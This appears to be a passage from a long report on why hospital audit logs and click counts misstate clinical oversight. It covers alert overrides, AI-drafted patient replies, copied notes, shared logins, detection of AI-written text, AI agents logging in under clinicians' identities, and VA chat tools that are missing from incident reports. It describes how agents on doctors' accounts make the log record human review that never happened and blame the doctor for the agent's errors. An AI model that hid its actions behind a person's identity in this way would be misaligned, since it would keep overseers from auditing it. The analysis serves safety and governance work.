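"Will monitor" was the most common reason and the least reliable. Doctors who left the explanation blank usually had a plausible reason in their notes, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the four reasons were checked against different criteria, and it is easier to find a possible reason somewhere in a chart than a particular test within a particular time. Doctors who override less may also follow through more often. Even so, a hospital that sorted its overrides by how good the stated reasons looked would have put more trust in the less reliable group.

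A doctor who writes "will monitor" may mean it and then forget, or assume that a colleague will order the test. The log records only the intention, but anyone who reads it later may take it as evidence that the monitoring took place, which makes prescribing look safer than it is.

Other reasons have no content. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that prescribers in two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they selected "physician approved override", which only restates that an override occurred. Of the reasons they typed themselves, 68% were meaningless characters.

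A rarely used reason can be more informative. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined intensive care units at an American hospital where prescribers could label an alert inaccurate. They did so in only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers checked 93 of these and agreed with the override in 61. Some of the alerts were plainly wrong. For one patient, the software warned against other drugs in salt water because the allergy entry for heparin also listed the salt water it came in. But all 15 of the interaction alerts that prescribers called inaccurate were correct. The label helped find faulty allergy and dose alerts, but switching off interaction alerts because of it would have been dangerous.

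### Accepted, then ordered again

Hospitals tend to scrutinise overrides and take acceptances at face value, but the Seoul study gives them good reason to check acceptances too. The system it examined showed warnings in the order screen without requiring a response, and the log counted an alert as accepted if the doctor then changed or dropped the order. Park and colleagues reclassified the alert as overridden if the same patient got the same prescription within 48 hours.

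According to the log, doctors overrode 200 of the 382 alerts and accepted 182. The chart review found 355 overrides, or 92.9%. The paper does not give a breakdown, but these totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances (85%) were really overrides. An earlier study at the same hospital, using only the log, reported an override rate of 61.9%, but comparing the two studies is weaker evidence because the hospital had changed its alert database in between and the later study selected different alerts.

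Most of the repeated orders were probably medically appropriate, since most of the alerts were irrelevant. But the record makes the alerts look far more persuasive than they were.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found errors in both directions. The alert appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It recommended a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked. The doctor could accept, override with a reason, or choose "remind me next visit", which required no reason. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred 14.6%.

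Accepting an alert only moved the orders to a list for signature. Doctors placed the blood test on that list after 28.2% of alerts and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly 9% of alerts led directly to a blood test. Doctors could also request advice from a kidney specialist, but none signed such a request from the alert.

The alert did more good than these click figures indicate. The study was part of a randomised trial in which the software ran silently for a second group of doctors, identifying the same kinds of patients without showing a warning. Doctors who saw the alert took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, against 34.6% in the silent group, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many of these doctors had apparently dismissed the alert, talked to the patient or repeated the measurement, and then ordered the treatment in the usual way.

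The timing explains some of the overrides. The alert blocked the chart at the start of the visit, and one doctor typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early". The paper suggests that some doctors may have used "remind me next visit" to avoid giving a reason. Meanwhile, four patients' charts contained a drug that the doctor had apparently ordered by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, in a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it. That order would have counted in the log as a success for the alert.

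Pharmacists' logs have a similar gap. *The Use of a Decision Support System in Swedish Pharmacies* found that pharmacists closed few alerts but often solved the problem anyway. They left the alerts open because they were short of time or wanted colleagues to see them.

### Deterioration and sepsis alerts

AI warning systems have the same problem, and the right response is often harder to define. DeepCARS, a Korean system, uses deep learning to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest. At one university hospital, a high score triggered a text message to the patient's doctor and the nurses' station. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) covers 830 patients with high scores. For 489 of them, doctors transferred the patient to intensive care, consulted a specialist or formally decided to forgo life-sustaining treatment. They only observed the other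 341.

A dashboard might count the alerts for those 341 patients as ignored, yet these patients died much less often than the others. The authors conclude that doctors were using information the software lacked, such as how frail a patient was. That is plausible, but the death rates do not prove it. The "active" group included patients whom doctors had agreed not to put on a ventilator or resuscitate, so more deaths were expected in that group. The study also relied on medical records, which do not reliably show whether a doctor examined the patient and decided to wait or never read the message.

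Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is another common target for AI alerts. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians explained why they dismissed alerts from the tool built into Epic, a widely used electronic health record. Sometimes they disagreed with the alert, but other times they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis or were not on the team responsible for the patient. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, the prediction and the dismissal are both right, but the dismissal still counts against the tool in its override rate.

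Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should instead ask whether a sepsis alert changes care safely, for instance by speeding up blood cultures and appropriate antibiotics without causing overtreatment. This is a better test, but it requires a comparison with care given without the alert, which clicks can't provide.

Some developers treat a falling override rate as an achievement, but it is one only if the AI is right. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) reports that a method for scoring the AI's confidence reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and presents this as closer agreement between the AI and clinicians. A review called *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the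 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice. They do show that people often accept bad advice, which an acceptance rate would not distinguish from trust in a good tool.

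### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have also begun using language models to draft answers to patients' messages. A doctor can start from the draft or from a blank page, and the log records which. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared that choice with the replies doctors sent at a large Dutch hospital in 2024, where GPT-4 wrote the drafts.

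Doctors chose the draft for 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. In 302 of those 529, the word overlap between the draft and the sent message was below 10%, as measured by BLEU-1. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, started from the draft and had more overlap than that. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have clicked on the draft by accident when they wanted a blank page.

The amount of overlap also depends on the score used. The same 302 replies had a median overlap of 58% with their drafts on ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words, compared with 16% for replies that began blank. Some doctors in this group probably used more of the draft than the first score suggests. The 58% adoption rate almost certainly overstates how useful the drafts were, but it is unclear by how much.

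Click counts could even rank departments in the wrong order. Gynaecologists started from the draft in 69% of replies and kidney specialists in 44%, but gynaecologists kept at least a tenth of the text in 27% of those replies, against 67% for kidney specialists. Multiplying the two percentages shows that gynaecologists kept at least a tenth of the draft in 19% of all replies and kidney specialists in 29%. A manager looking only at clicks would have concluded that the tool suited gynaecology better, though the numbers are small, at 108 and 68 replies.

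Counting changed words also gives every word the same weight. In an example from the Dutch study, the draft told a patient with norovirus to send a stool sample three weeks after the symptoms, and the doctor's reply said four. The doctor had rewritten the rest of the draft too, but changing only that number would have changed the medical advice while leaving the edit rate close to zero. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes examples from another study in which doctors kept the draft's pleasantries and changed its substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) lists edit distance, a count of the changes between two texts, among the common measures in this field.

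A low edit rate is the most worrying case, because it can mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, so some must have edited a draft and left the mistake in. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

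Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long day. Either way, a log would record these faulty drafts as approved by a doctor. The Dutch hospital, like others, relies on the doctor's review to make the drafts safe, so approval without review makes the tool look safer than it is.

### Making click counts informative

Counting clicks is still worthwhile. It takes almost no extra work once the log exists, covers every user and can continue for years, whereas chart reviews are slow and usually stop when the study ends. A change in the override rate can alert a hospital to a problem even if it does not identify the cause. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, the rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which would be a good reason to investigate. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026) recommends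 recording and analysing overrides of AI because repeated ones may reveal a model error, an obstacle in the workflow or a patient preference that the model does not account for. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) proposes the frequency and context of overrides as measures of human oversight.

The override rate is more useful when broken down. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) suggests separating overrides by specialty, ward and seniority. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, for example, alerts warned doctors that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. But 845 of the 882 overrides involved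 patients with a record of taking such a drug before. For patients without that record, doctors overrode about 4% of alerts. This breakdown suggests that doctors were mostly making one particular judgement, which a pharmacist could then check, rather than showing the widespread indifference that the overall rate suggests.

Someone has to compare a sample of clicks with what happened afterwards to know whether the judgements were right. The sample can be small. If reviewers pick 100 "will monitor" overrides at random and find that the monitoring was done in 35, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the stated reason is unreliable. Software could do part of the work by searching for the promised test, or for a repeat of the cancelled order within 48 hours.

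Logs can also be used to check roughly whether anyone looked into an alert. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, doctors went straight from the alert to the patient's record in 208 of 616 cases. For drafted replies, a hospital could have a second clinician review a sample without knowing which messages began as AI drafts, and could repeat Biro's test with its own staff. A hospital that introduces an alert gradually can first run the software silently for some doctors, as Samal and colleagues did, to learn what those doctors do without the alert.

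The sample should include acceptances as well as overrides. Park and colleagues found the repeated prescriptions only because they pulled the charts for 182 alerts that doctors had accepted, according to the log.

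## Copied notes and borrowed logins: who the record says did the work

Checking an override against the patient's chart works only if the doctor named in the log made the override and wrote the notes. But clinicians have long copied text from earlier notes, so the person who signs a note may have written little of it. They have also long borrowed each other's logins, so the person named on an entry may not have been at the computer. The same problems now arise when clinicians paste text from chatbots and when software agents work through clinicians' accounts.

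### How much of a note its author typed

In 2017 Wang, Khanna and Najafi analysed 23,630 progress notes, the regular updates that hospital staff write on each patient. The notes were written by 460 doctors and medical students at the University of California, San Francisco, where the Epic record software logged the source of every character. The writers had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*. An earlier conference abstract on the same notes, *how original characterizing the source of text in progress notes*, explains the categories. Copied text came from the writer's previous note or from another source, such as a scan result. Imported text came from templates, or from lab results and vital signs that the software filled in.

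Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, used a different method on a far larger collection. They analyzed all 104 million notes on adult patients that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote from 2015 to 2020. Their software counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. About 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a note by someone else.

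Matching text this way works with any record software, but it can't distinguish copying from two authors using the same template. It also misses anything an author reworded, so the researchers think they probably underestimated the total.

Steinkamp and colleagues do not blame clinicians for copying notes. Record software typically requires a new note for each visit or hospital day, and a separate one from each clinician. Much of a patient's information stays the same from day to day, and copying it into the newest note is the main way to keep it where colleagues will see it. The researchers therefore warn that simply banning copying would scatter this information across hundreds of old notes. They would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit, with a history of who changed what.

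### How a copied error spreads

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, looked for mistakes in copied text at a medical intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Residents (doctors in training) wrote most of the unit's documentation. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of their notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

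One reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 residents' notes with drug records, scan reports, orders and other evidence. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes (86%). Most of the errors (320) were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was due. Another 143 contradicted the evidence, and 58 were outdated statements.

These numbers do not show that copying caused the errors, because the reviewer did not check typed text for comparison. Out-of-date statements were the only type of error more common in notes with more copied text. That correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect), though copying would be expected to produce this kind of error. The study did not assess whether any of the errors affected patients.

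According to a copied passage in one of the notes, a patient's blood oxygen measurement had improved "today" and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The measurement had fallen since the passage was originally written, and the team had restarted the drug.

If a second resident copies the same passage the next day, and a third the day after, the chart will contain three signed notes saying that the team is stopping dobutamine. A visiting specialist might take them as three doctors' independent judgements, although two of the doctors only pasted the text. A safety reviewer who compares the notes with the drug record might conclude that nurses kept giving the drug against the doctors' plan, and count a medication error that never happened. If the first resident corrects the original note, the copies stay wrong. Steinkamp and colleagues describe errors that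 spread this way until there are too many copies to correct.

Copying can also make care look more thorough than it was. In 18 of the 173 notes, the whole physical examination section came from another author. Such a note would read the same whether the resident who signed it had examined the patient and found nothing new or had not examined the patient.

Finding the original author is hard, even with software that logs the source of every character. Grattan and colleagues warn that Epic may credit an intermediate author instead of the first. Steinkamp and colleagues had a similar problem because they assumed the most recent matching note was the source. In the dobutamine example, either method could attribute the passage in the third note to the second resident, who wrote none of it.

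### Borrowed logins

The log still shows who filed a note when clinicians copy text into it, but it can show the wrong person when they share a login. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), asked medical staff in Israel whether a colleague had ever given them a password. The researchers avoided asking respondents whether they had given out their own, which might have felt like an accusation. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said yes, including all 45 residents and 38 of the 66 nurses. The 171 who gave a number reported a total of 814 passwords, an average of nearly five each.

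The 73.6% is not a reliable estimate for medical staff in general. The researchers emailed the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups, and they estimate that about 2,500 people saw it in total. Only 12% answered, and people with a story about passwords may have been more likely to respond. The true figure for the 2,500 could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the others had ever received a colleague's password, to 97%, if all of them had. The survey also asked whether people had ever received one, so a senior doctor could have been remembering something from years earlier, and it did not ask how often people used the passwords.

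Asked why they had borrowed a login, 83% of interns said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, and 69% said their permissions were too limited. For nurses, the figures were 10% and 15%. According to the paper, medical students in Israel can change departments as often as every week, while registering for an account is slow. Nurses have more precisely defined duties, so it is easier to give them an account that fits the job.

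Other studies suggest that password sharing also happens outside Israel, though they provide no better estimate of how common it is. Most of the hospital staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said that it happened. The usual explanations were a lack of time or not having a computer nearby. One doctor imagined a busy colleague who gets a phone call about a patient's medicine and answers, "Just fix it, I'm busy". Respondents to *Electronic prescription systems in Greece*, a survey of health professionals, commented that employees inevitably know one another's passwords.

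Suppose an intern without an account orders a drug using a senior doctor's login and gets the dose wrong. The log records the order under the senior doctor's name, so if the hospital investigates, it may retrain the wrong person. The order will also appear to come from an authorised prescriber, so the hospital's access controls will seem to have worked. The record won't show that the hospital failed to give the intern an account.

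Stricter security might not help. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff can leave a smart card for a colleague as easily as they can share a password, and that fingerprint checks might push them back to paper. They propose instead that every account include an option to take one action with full permissions, which would automatically notify a senior doctor or security officer. The intern could then order the drug under their own name, and the log would show the override for someone to review.

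### What an audit log can establish

The times in an audit log can be quite accurate for the events it captures. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) compared the log with observers' timings of 101 visits to nine primary care doctors in California. The average difference was a minute or less at each step the log recorded, and usually less than 30 seconds.

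Individual visits varied more. The standard deviation for the doctor's log-in time was 1.5 minutes, so an error of two minutes in a single visit would not be unusual. The researchers also used the observations to improve their rules for interpreting the log, so agreement might be somewhat worse on new visits.

The log had gaps, which the paper calls "black holes", wherever people were not using the computer. The longest gap, between the doctor entering the room and logging in, averaged 2.6 minutes according to the paper's table and 4.6 according to its text. Either is a substantial part of a 15-minute appointment. Differences between doctors explained 62% of the variation, so a manager who relied on log-in times would underestimate some doctors' time with patients more than others'. Yan and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates based on the observed visits, which a clinic can do only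 if someone has observed its visits.

The problem is well known but rarely measured. Of the 102 log studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, 22 acknowledged that logs do not fully capture clinical work, part of which happens outside the record system. Measured time inside the system also depends on how each vendor defines activity. Epic's measure stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke, while that of Cerner, another large vendor, allows gaps of up to 45 seconds. If a doctor reads a scan report for 30 seconds without touching the mouse or keyboard, Epic's measure counts only the first five seconds, while Cerner's counts all 30.

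Of the eight studies that validated their measures, three compared doctors' working hours in the log with the doctors' own reports or with location tracking. Others checked which clinicians had treated which patients, or how long people spent in the system. None of the eight set out to check whether the person at the keyboard owned the account. The log is therefore much better evidence for some questions than for others:

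| Question | What the log can establish |
|---|---|
| When did someone open the test result? | Usually the time to within a few minutes |
| Whose account did they use? | The account name |
| Who was at the keyboard? | Not directly, though one account active in two places at once would be a clue |
| Did they read the result? | Only how long it was open or how soon the next action followed |
| Who composed the text of a note? | Sometimes the source of each passage, but possibly not the first author |
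| What did they look up on a private phone? | Nothing |

### Pasted AI text and labels

The ordinary audit log does not identify text that a doctor has brought in from a private chatbot. Grattan and colleagues sorted text into three groups: copied from elsewhere in the chart, generated by a template, or entered directly by typing or dictation. A paragraph from ChatGPT does not fit any of them. If the doctor retypes it, the software will count it as the doctor's own typing. If the doctor pastes it, the software may log a paste, but it cannot detect that an AI wrote the words.

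A hospital can label AI-written text more easily when its own software produces the draft. The Dutch hospital's log labelled replies to patients this way, but the label applied to the whole reply, even when the doctor had rewritten most of the draft. Counting every labelled reply as AI-written would exaggerate the AI's contribution. A reply would also have no label if the doctor started with a blank page and pasted in text from another chatbot.

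Labelling each character, as Epic does for copied text, would deal with heavy editing, because the labels would be deleted with the words. It would work less well for small edits, because changing a single word can change the medical meaning, as with the stool-sample instructions in the Dutch study, while nearly all the characters would still be labelled as the AI's.

Pasting can also erase the record that an AI wrote the text. Suppose a doctor keeps an AI-written sentence in Monday's note and a colleague copies it into Tuesday's. If the software stores only the latest source, it will record Tuesday's sentence as copied from the first doctor and lose the link to the AI. To keep the link, the software has to store the original source along with each later one. Epic sometimes credits an intermediate author, which suggests that this is not trivial to do.

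Labels also help only if someone looks at them. In San Francisco, clinicians could see which parts of a note were copied, but the software hid this by default. A reviewer can still use hidden labels, as Grattan and colleagues did when they highlighted the copied text to check it. Without labels, the US veterans' health service has been unable to trace which of its notes AI helped to write.

An experiment in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) suggests why the text's origin matters later. The researchers added AI-generated text to hospital records older than today's language models, then had language models summarise the records. The additions changed the summaries. Some of the added text cautiously suggested diagnoses that the record did not support. These passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A clinician checked 24 pairs of summaries and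 agreed with the automated evaluation in 22. The AI text was synthetic, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

A claim restated in a summary spreads much like a copied error but is harder to trace. The summary rewords the claim, so a search for matching ten-word runs would miss it. If a doctor then copies the summary into a note, an AI's guess could look like a diagnosis the patient has had for years.

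### Can anyone recognise AI text afterwards?

Clinicians are not good at spotting AI-written text. In *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026), four doctors and five medical students each read 100 medical reports in English and French, half of them written by the language model Phi-4. They identified the author correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier the researchers trained for the task was right 98% of the time.

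The paper concludes that hospitals need automated detection, but 98% is probably too optimistic for everyday use. The classifier was trained and tested on reports from the same model, and nobody had edited the AI reports or mixed them with human text. The human reports were published cases and sample transcripts, not real hospital notes. The paper predicts that real notes, which are full of abbreviations and shorthand, will be easier to distinguish from AI text. That may be true of notes written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, but it may not hold when a doctor pastes two AI sentences into a note full of shorthand and copied text.

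Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, tested detectors on hospital discharge summaries and AI-written counterparts. One was Binoculars, a general-purpose detector that compares how predictable two language models find a text. The researchers set a strict threshold, at which a detector would wrongly flag only one human text in 1,000. The results for Binoculars depended heavily on which model had written the summary:

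| Model that wrote the text | Share Binoculars caught |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% |
| o3-mini | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3% |

All four models are now old. The detector looks much better on a less demanding statistic, the AUROC. Given one text by DeepSeek-R1 and one by a human, Binoculars would rank them correctly 89% of the time. A hospital that saw only that number might not realise that the detector would miss more than nine in ten of the AI texts at the strict threshold.

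Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to specialised language. A general model finds medical prose unfamiliar whoever wrote it, so human and AI texts get similar scores. Their own detector, DivScore, adds a second model that has been trained on medical answers from a larger AI. It calculates:

score = *H* / *C*

*H* is how uncertain the medical model is about each next word, and *C* reflects how much the medical and general models' predictions differ. AI text should be predictable to the medical model but not to the general one, so it should score low. DivScore ranked pairs of discharge summaries correctly more than 99.8% of the time for all four models. This is strong evidence that detectors can work on clinical language, but again the test used complete AI documents.

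Light use of AI is harder to detect. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) applied a detector to articles in a medical journal, and the detector flagged only 40% of those whose authors had disclosed using a language model. Some of these authors may have used it only to polish a few sentences, so some of the misses may not have been mistakes. But a hospital would have the same difficulty with a note that a doctor had asked a chatbot to tidy up. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), a review, reports that false accusations of AI use fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers, which would be a serious drawback in a hospital with many foreign-trained staff.

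Suppose AI wrote 500 (5%) of a hospital's 10,000 notes. A detector that is right 98% of the time for both AI and human notes would flag 490 of the AI notes and 190 of the human ones. More than a quarter of the flagged notes would be human, and AI use would appear to be 6.8%. If staff had used DeepSeek-R1 and the hospital had used Binoculars at the strict threshold, Binoculars would flag about 42 AI notes and ten human ones, so AI use would appear to be about 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure.

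The hospital can correct for these errors if it knows how the detector performs on its own notes. Let *q* be the share of notes flagged, *s* the share of AI notes that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human notes that it flags by mistake. Then:

true share = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the first detector, this is (0.068 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), which gives the correct 5%. But *s* depends on which AI the staff used and how much they edited the output. If the hospital assumed GPT-4o when staff had used DeepSeek-R1, its corrected estimate would be about 0.6%. When staff use private chatbots, the hospital usually doesn't know what to assume, so a detector is better for finding notes to investigate than for measuring how much staff use AI.

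### AI agents on clinicians' accounts

An AI agent needs access to a hospital's systems to carry out multi-step tasks, such as rescheduling an appointment or preparing a request for an insurer to approve a treatment. The hospital can give the agent a service account, which belongs to a piece of software, or let it act with a clinician's identity and permissions.

*Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a survey of 250 US health care leaders, published in September 2026 by Imprivata, a company that sells login and identity software. The survey found that 35% of the organisations ran agents under clinicians' identities, 46% used a mixture of clinicians' identities and service accounts, and only 16% used service accounts alone.

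These figures probably exaggerate how common the practice already is. In total, 81% of the organisations reported using clinicians' identities for agents, but only 72% had autonomous agents in use or on trial, so some respondents must have been describing plans or simpler tools. Imprivata also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its report does not include the response rate or the questions. The survey is better evidence that hospitals find the arrangement acceptable than of how many have adopted it.

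Unlike a borrowed password, this arrangement has the hospital's approval, but it can have the same effect on the log unless the software records the agent as well as the clinician. Suppose an agent preparing discharge papers opens a patient's dangerously high potassium result at 9:02, while the doctor whose account it uses is in surgery. The doctor never sees the result, but the log shows that the doctor's account opened it. If the patient comes to harm, a lawyer could use that entry to argue that the doctor had seen the result and ignored it. A hospital checking whether doctors supervise its agents might count the same entry as human review.

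The agent's mistakes would also count as the doctor's. If it cancels an urgent appointment, the log will record a human error, which makes the agent look safer than it is. An evaluation of whether the agent saves time, however, could underestimate its benefit. Its clicks would come less than five seconds apart, so Epic's measure could count them as the doctor's active work, and the doctor might seem to spend longer in the record after starting to use the agent.

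Reviewers could look for actions too fast for a person, such as opening 40 charts in a minute, but they would miss an agent that worked at a human pace. Giving each agent its own account and recording which clinician it is acting for is more dependable. In Imprivata's survey, 86% of leaders were fairly confident that they could fully govern what agents did, but only 17% thought that existing ways of managing identity would work without changes.

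The new accounts would also need suitable permissions. The Israeli interns borrowed passwords because they had no account or theirs did not let them do their jobs. If a hospital gives an agent an account that blocks half of its tasks, staff will be tempted to run it under a doctor's login.

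## Chat tools in the US veterans' health service: incident reports that never mention AI

The oversight record can fail even when clinicians use approved AI tools under their own names. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work involving patient information. They are VA GPT, which the VA built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians use them to draft notes and summarise patients' care.

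The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, examined this practice in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026. The inspectors found that VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work or identify which records staff had written with them. They also searched VA's incident reports for any mention of AI and found none.

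### From the chart to the chat tool and back

This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The VA Library Network's training slides for staff, *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025), list both tools as approved for patient data. Staff log in to VA GPT with their VA credentials and can upload up to 20 PDF files at a time. The slides also list chatbots that staff may use but must not give patient data, such as Perplexity and OpenEvidence, with the note "Allowed ≠ Approved!" VA also gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT.

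The gap comes from copying and pasting. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), users give the chat tool clinical information and a prompt, and can then copy the output into the electronic health record. The inspector general considered the risk serious enough to issue a memo five months before the full report.

Suppose a doctor asks VA GPT to summarize a veteran's last five visits. The summary leaves out that a colleague stopped one of the patient's drugs in March because it was damaging the kidneys. The doctor doesn't notice and signs the note. The table shows what each system would probably record, inferred from how such systems work because the inspector general did not publish their logs.

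| Step | Health record | Chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor opens the five earlier notes | Account, patient, notes and time | Nothing |
| The doctor pastes them into VA GPT with a prompt | Nothing, or at most that someone copied text | Account, time and perhaps the pasted text |
| VA GPT returns a summary | Nothing | Perhaps the summary |
| The doctor pastes the summary into a new note | A new draft | Nothing |
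| The doctor signs the note | The doctor as author, and the time | Nothing |

Weeks later, another doctor relies on the note and restarts the drug, and the patient's kidneys get worse. The investigator will find a signed note with an important fact missing. Doctors also leave things out, so the investigator has no particular reason to suspect AI and will probably file the case as a medication error.

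VA has an advantage over a hospital whose staff use private chatbots, because the doctor used a VA account for both systems. If the doctor used VA GPT at 10:05 and signed the note at 10:12, AI may well have helped write it, although the doctor could have been asking about something else. If VA GPT keeps the text, an investigator could compare it with the note. The inspector general did not report whether the tools keep it, but found that VA had no way to identify AI-assisted records afterwards.

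### What VA could count

VA did have some idea of how many people used the tools. VA GPT had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. But that count does not show how many users were writing about patients, because VA employs many people who never see patients, and the library's slides suggest using the tools for performance reviews and project plans.

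The inspector general looked for indirect evidence on two AI discussion sites that VA hosts on Microsoft Teams. Between October 9, 2025 and January 6, 2026, one site had 10,997 active users and the other had 4,835. Some of these users may never have used a chat tool. Most seem to have come to read. The larger site had 1,303 posts and replies, so at least 88% of its active users posted nothing.

The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), an article on a blog about federal agencies, points out that this number is not in the inspector general's report and probably comes from adding the two sites' user counts. Some people may have used both sites, so the sum is not a reliable count of site users. It is also far below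 the number of VA GPT users, and it does not estimate clinical use.

The best evidence of what clinicians did with the tools is a collection of prompts. Two employees had built an app, hosted on the larger site, where colleagues could share prompts they found useful. The inspectors classified 79 of the app's 135 prompts (59%) as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes.

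This is good evidence that staff used the tools for notes, but 59% is not the clinical share of all use. People chose which prompts to upload, and they are more likely to share a template for a discharge summary than a one-off question about a patient's rash. The collection also counts each prompt once, however often people used it.

### Four explanations for the zero

VA staff report errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, according to the AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety. The inspector general's report does not give the search terms or the period searched, so the result does not establish a rate of zero in 180,000. A search for "AI" might also miss a report that mentioned only "Copilot".

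The tools may have done little harm, which would explain why the incident reports never mention AI. The inspector general did not identify any patient whom they had harmed, and clinicians are supposed to check the drafts. But the drafts probably contained some serious errors. The inspector general cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which AI-written clinical documentation had a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, or made-up content. Of these hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

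If the hallucination rate is per sentence, about 0.66% of sentences would contain a major hallucination (1.5% × 44%). A 30-sentence note would then have about an 18% chance of containing at least one, assuming errors are independent. The study did not test VA's tools, and newer models may do better. Clinicians would catch many errors, but if staff wrote tens of thousands of notes this way, some would very likely reach a patient's record.

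Staff may also have seen the harm without realising that AI contributed to it. In the kidney example, the second doctor knows only that a colleague's note was wrong. The first doctor might remember using VA GPT, but only if somebody asks, and by then weeks may have passed.

A report can also leave out AI because of how staff categorize it. The AI lead told the inspectors that a patient safety manager might choose a category based on what happened to the patient and not identify the chat tool's role. The AI lead called this "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

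Finally, the reporting system had no AI category. The National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The missing category cannot by itself explain why no reports mentioned AI, because a reporter could still have written "AI" in the description. But it probably made such mentions less likely, since a list of causes also reminds people what to look for.

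The expected number of reports that mention AI is:

expected reports = *N* × *h* × *r* × *m*

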